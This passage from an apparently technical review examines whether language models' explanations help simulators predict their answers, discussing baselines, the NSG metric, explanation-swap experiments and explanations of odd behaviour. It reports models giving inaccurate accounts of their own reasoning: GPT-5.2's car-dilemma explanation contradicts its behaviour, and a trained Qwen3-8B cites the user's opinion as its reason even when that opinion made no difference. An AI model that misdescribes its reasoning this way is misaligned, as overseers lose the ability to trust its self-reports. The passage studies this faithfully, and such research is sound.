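Another recommendation is to test on more of the classifier's errors, which reveal the most about it. This lowers the score for always giving the true label, but a simulator that makes the same errors as the classifier can still predict them without the explanation. Balancing the test against the simulator's own answers would be a more direct remedy. The experimenter would first collect the simulator's names-only predictions, then choose texts so that the classifier agrees with half of them and disagrees with the other half.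 A simulator relying only on prior knowledge would then score 50%, whatever the source of that knowledge. Each simulator would need its own set of texts, which would make scores harder to compare. A simulator whose answers vary from run to run would also need a second names-only round on the chosen texts, because some of the disagreements in the first round would have occurred by chance.

The replication tested only simulators with no more than 15 billion parameters, which answered without step-by-step reasoning and had probably seen these tasks in training. Larger models may be more likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could adopt reversed labels, while small ones mostly ignored them. A larger simulator might therefore make better use of an explanation, but it might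 also share more of the task model's errors.

Finally, Poché and colleagues suggest novel tasks that a simulator can't solve from memory. Researchers who test people have done this for years, often by using imaginary aliens. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict which foods or medicines a system would recommend to an alien. Every question involved a different alien, so people couldn't apply what they had learned from earlier questions, and a dictionary defined terms such as "spices" so that everyone started with the same knowledge. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) asked participants to act as zookeepers and feed an invented species. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) removed every mention of AI and attributed its explanations to an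 "alien researcher", which also kept people's trust in AI from affecting the results.

Language models used in place of human participants may resemble them least on the invented tasks that best remove prior knowledge. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared a familiar task, judging whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, with an unfamiliar one about the safety of an unknown chemical. One of their two best models matched people's accuracy less closely on the unfamiliar task.

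### When the simulator is a person

People also bring their own answers to a prediction test, as the experiments on belief projection showed, so a names-only baseline would be useful in human studies too. But people may share fewer errors with the task model than a language model does, at least for images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than expected from their accuracies alone. By this measure, image networks agreed strongly with each other. Their agreement with people was only a little above chance, and close to zero for line drawings and for pictures with one object's shape and another's texture.

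Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found a similar split with small everyday photographs. Thirteen classifiers made mistakes that were similar to one another's but different from those in three sets of human labels. Error balancing should therefore remove more of the prior-knowledge confound when people predict an image classifier than when another network predicts it. Some of the confound will remain, because the classifiers also did worse on the photographs that people found hard.

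The problem with renamed classes applies more directly to human participants. Someone asked to predict "Class A" or "Class B" will try to work out what the letters stand for, and a heatmap that marks a beak or wheels will help. If her score rises, she may have learned only which letter means "bird". A comparison group given only the key to the letters would show how much of the gain came from knowing what they mean.

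## Language models explaining themselves

In the replication by Poché and colleagues, a separate language model wrote the rationales, and the simulators could often make correct predictions without them by relying on task knowledge. A language model can also explain its own answers. In 2026, one group found that self-explanations helped simulators predict all 18 of the models it tested, while another found that ordinary self-explanations didn't help.

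### Precision without a baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the source of the hummingbird example, tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly. Language models wrote follow-up questions like this one for each explanation, and people judged whether the explanation, together with common sense, implied an answer. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer, about four in ten on StrategyQA. Their main measure, simulation precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.

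The explanations sometimes failed badly. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Overall, precision was 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and 85% to 93% on a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer.

Chen and colleagues considered these scores low, but the scores are hard to interpret without a no-explanation baseline. The models answered 75.9% of StrategyQA's own questions correctly. Someone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers to follow-up questions of similar difficulty would therefore have scored about 76%, compared with the actual average precision of 79.8%. On the second task, GPT-4 was the simulator, so when it was predicting GPT-4, it could have scored well just by stating its own preference.

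As a check, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations. But people judged each explanation together with the answer it supported, so the rejected answer may have misled them as much as the explanation did.

### Patients who differ in one or two features

Mayne and colleagues added the missing no-explanation baseline. They turned records from six datasets into short descriptions of, for example, heart patients, employees or bank customers, and asked a model for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. The follow-up question was about another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car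 must hit one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

Five language models served as simulators. Even in the baseline, they saw the task model's first answer. The table shows their average accuracy for five of the 18 task models, including those with the smallest and largest gains.

| Task model | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
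|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

The last column is Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the net share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove, so an NSG of 36.5% means they removed a little over a third. The gain was statistically significant for every model but varied greatly by dataset, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions significantly worse.

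### Three scores for one improvement

Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 90% to 95% in one experiment and from 50% to 60% in another. Which result looks better depends on the score used. The second gain is larger in percentage points, but the first removes half of the errors and the second only a fifth.

| Score | From 90% to 95% | From 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (simulatability gain) | 5 points | 10 points |
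| Ratio (as in Utility scores) | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| NSG | 50% | 20% |

The difference is how many more predictions out of 100 are right with explanations, which is what matters to someone who has to make them. NSG is the share of the baseline's errors that the explanations eliminate, so the same gain in accuracy gives a higher NSG when the baseline is high, but a lower ratio.

NSG is also much noisier when the baseline is near 100%. If the gain has a margin of error of one point, the margin for NSG is about 3 points at a baseline of 70% but 50 points at a baseline of 98%. Losses can count for more than gains, since a rise from 80% to 90% gives an NSG of +50% but a fall from 90% to 80% gives −100%. An average over several datasets can therefore depend heavily on one dataset with a high baseline.

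An NSG of 100% is usually impossible because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model says "yes" in 90% of runs, nobody can predict a single run with more than 90% accuracy. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find the best possible score, which comes from always predicting the model's most common answer. The limit was an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' measured scores were nearly equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's was 46% of its limit and Gemma's was 38%.

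NSG doesn't remove the effect of the simulator's ability either. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%. They raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger simulator, from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of about 23%.

### Learning to expect the same answer

Without explanations, the simulators often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 20.4% when it had explanations. If the answer stayed the same in about 65% of all pairs, this improvement would account for its whole gain of 11.9 points.

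A good explanation should have this effect. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's chest pain, a small change in age probably won't change the diagnosis. But any text that supports the original answer might also lead a simulator to predict that the answer will stay the same. Mayne and colleagues balanced the true labels of the records. Unlike Hase and Bansal, they didn't make sure that the model's answer changed half the time.

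They also report that between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five simulators were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the explanation clearly misdescribed its behaviour. But these percentages have no baseline, so they may include cases where the simulators would have been wrong without the explanation or where the model's answer varied by chance.

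### Explanations from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family as task models and excluded simulators related to the models involved. The table's last column shows the share of the gain that disappeared after the swap.

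| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, swapped explanation | Advantage of own explanation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 8% |

Every advantage was statistically significant, but the advantages are measured in points of NSG. They amount to about 0.5 to 1.2 points of simulation accuracy. A model given only the question and the answer provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

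One pair of explanations is an example from the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models gave different predictions for a similar employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

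Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't produce hidden reasoning, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from models describing reasoning that other models can't see.

The other nine tenths may be general information about the task or encouragement to expect the same answer, but it may also include true information about the model. Two models that give the same answer often have similar reasons, so one model's explanation can describe the other quite well. The swap therefore measures only the information that the model alone can supply, which may be less than its explanation contains about it. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped explanations only with each other, the advantage was larger, between 3.4 and 8.9 points of NSG.

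In the Wikipedia experiment by Hong and Roth, Llama's chains of thought were about 90% as useful for predicting Mistral and Qwen as those models' own, which is close to the result of Mayne and colleagues. Llama's added an average of 18.2 points for the two models, while their own added 18.4 and 22.3, an average of 20.3. Llama's chains of thought added more for Llama itself, 24.0 points, but this difference overstates how much of the benefit was specific to Llama, because predictions of Mistral and Qwen were harder to improve.

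Anyone who wants to use self-explanations to check how a particular model makes decisions needs to know where the useful information comes from, because only the part specific to that model shows that it has information about itself that others can't guess. The source doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model.

### Declining to answer

Hong and Roth's earlier experiment used both people and language models as simulators. Explanations from GPT-4 raised the accuracy of 28 volunteers by only 2 points. The average gains were about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1.

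Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to answer every question, while the language models could decline a question if they classed the explained model's answer as impossible to infer, and a declined question counted as wrong. The table separates these effects for GPT-4's chains of thought, averaged over seven kinds of follow-up question. The volunteers' figures cover a smaller set of questions and also include explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

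| Simulator | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% → 85% | 84% → 86% | 44% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 81% | 84% → 86% | 54% → 70% |
| Volunteers | 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |

With explanations, the language models answered many more questions but were hardly more accurate on the ones they answered. If GPT-4.1 had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, its score would have been about 72% without explanations and 79% with them, a gain of 7 points instead of 16. If its guesses had been better than chance, the gain would probably have been even smaller.

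The volunteers' result is also uncertain. They made about 700 predictions in each round, so the margin of error is roughly 3 to 5 points even if every prediction was independent. Their gains ranged from −2 to +6 points across the seven kinds of question. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and often didn't help when the question changed an important condition. For example, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins because they have a different purpose, shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up question asked about Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The explanation doesn't make clear whether the different purpose and the risk of damage would still be enough for a "no".

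### Explaining surprising behaviour

The August 2026 paper *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

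An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for such behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. Simulators then judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. The researchers excluded edits with effects in between. In the baseline condition, the simulator saw the whole conversation, including the model's response. In the other condition, it also saw the model's explanation of its behaviour.

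Ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five simulators, and explanations from trained models helped only the weaker ones. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, and confident but wrong explanations misled them. The researchers had trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on the investigator's written findings to name specific causes and the edits that would test them.

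Another test shows how training can produce false confidence. After a user gave an opinion, the models judged whether someone in an online post had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never attributed its verdict to the user's opinion. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not, so it had learned to give this explanation without learning when it was true.

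The researchers also tested for privileged self-knowledge in a separate experiment. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of how one of them responded to edits, then repeated the training with records of the other. Neither model learned to predict itself better than the other model learned to predict it. This result doesn't directly contradict the swap experiment, because the models were small and were trained to answer "yes" or "no", not to explain themselves.

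### Why the results differ

The experiments gave simulators different information to start with and asked them about different kinds of change.

| Experiment | What the simulator sees without an explanation | Follow-up | Gain from ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A short description and a one-word answer | A similar case | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, volunteers | A question and a yes-or-no answer | An altered question | 2 points |
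| Hong and Roth, passages | A passage, a question and a short answer | Another question on the passage | 18 to 24 points (chains of thought), 3 to 4 points (written after the answer) |
| *Would this change your answer?* | A whole conversation | An edited prompt | None |

A one-word answer about a patient reveals almost nothing about the model's reasons, so an explanation can add a lot, but a long response to a user may already contain most of what the model would say about its reasons.

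The choice of test cases probably matters more. The patient and employee records were ordinary, and a sensible explanation of why one patient might have heart disease will often apply to the next. The August paper covers only behaviour that its investigator found unexpected. Even the edits that had little effect had seemed promising to the investigator, so a simulator couldn't dismiss them as implausible. A sensible explanation is likely to be wrong in these cases, and the general information that provided most of the benefit in the swap experiment is of little use. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the difference between classifying structured records and behaving oddly in open-ended conversations.

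The task also affects which kind of explanation works best. Chains of thought were far more useful than explanations written after the answer when the follow-up question was about the same passage. In one example, the chain of thought included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. This gave the simulator more information about the passage than about the model. In the tasks about patients and employees, the explanations the Qwen models wrote after answering helped more than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long, perhaps because the explanations listed only the important features.

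With the same records as Mayne and colleagues, researchers could also test whether the choice of cases explains the disagreement. They could select pairs in which several models gave the same first answer but the task model's second answer differed from the others'. General knowledge of the task would then suggest the wrong prediction, as it often does with surprising behaviour. If a model's own explanations still helped on these pairs and swapped ones did not, the benefit would have to come from information about that model.
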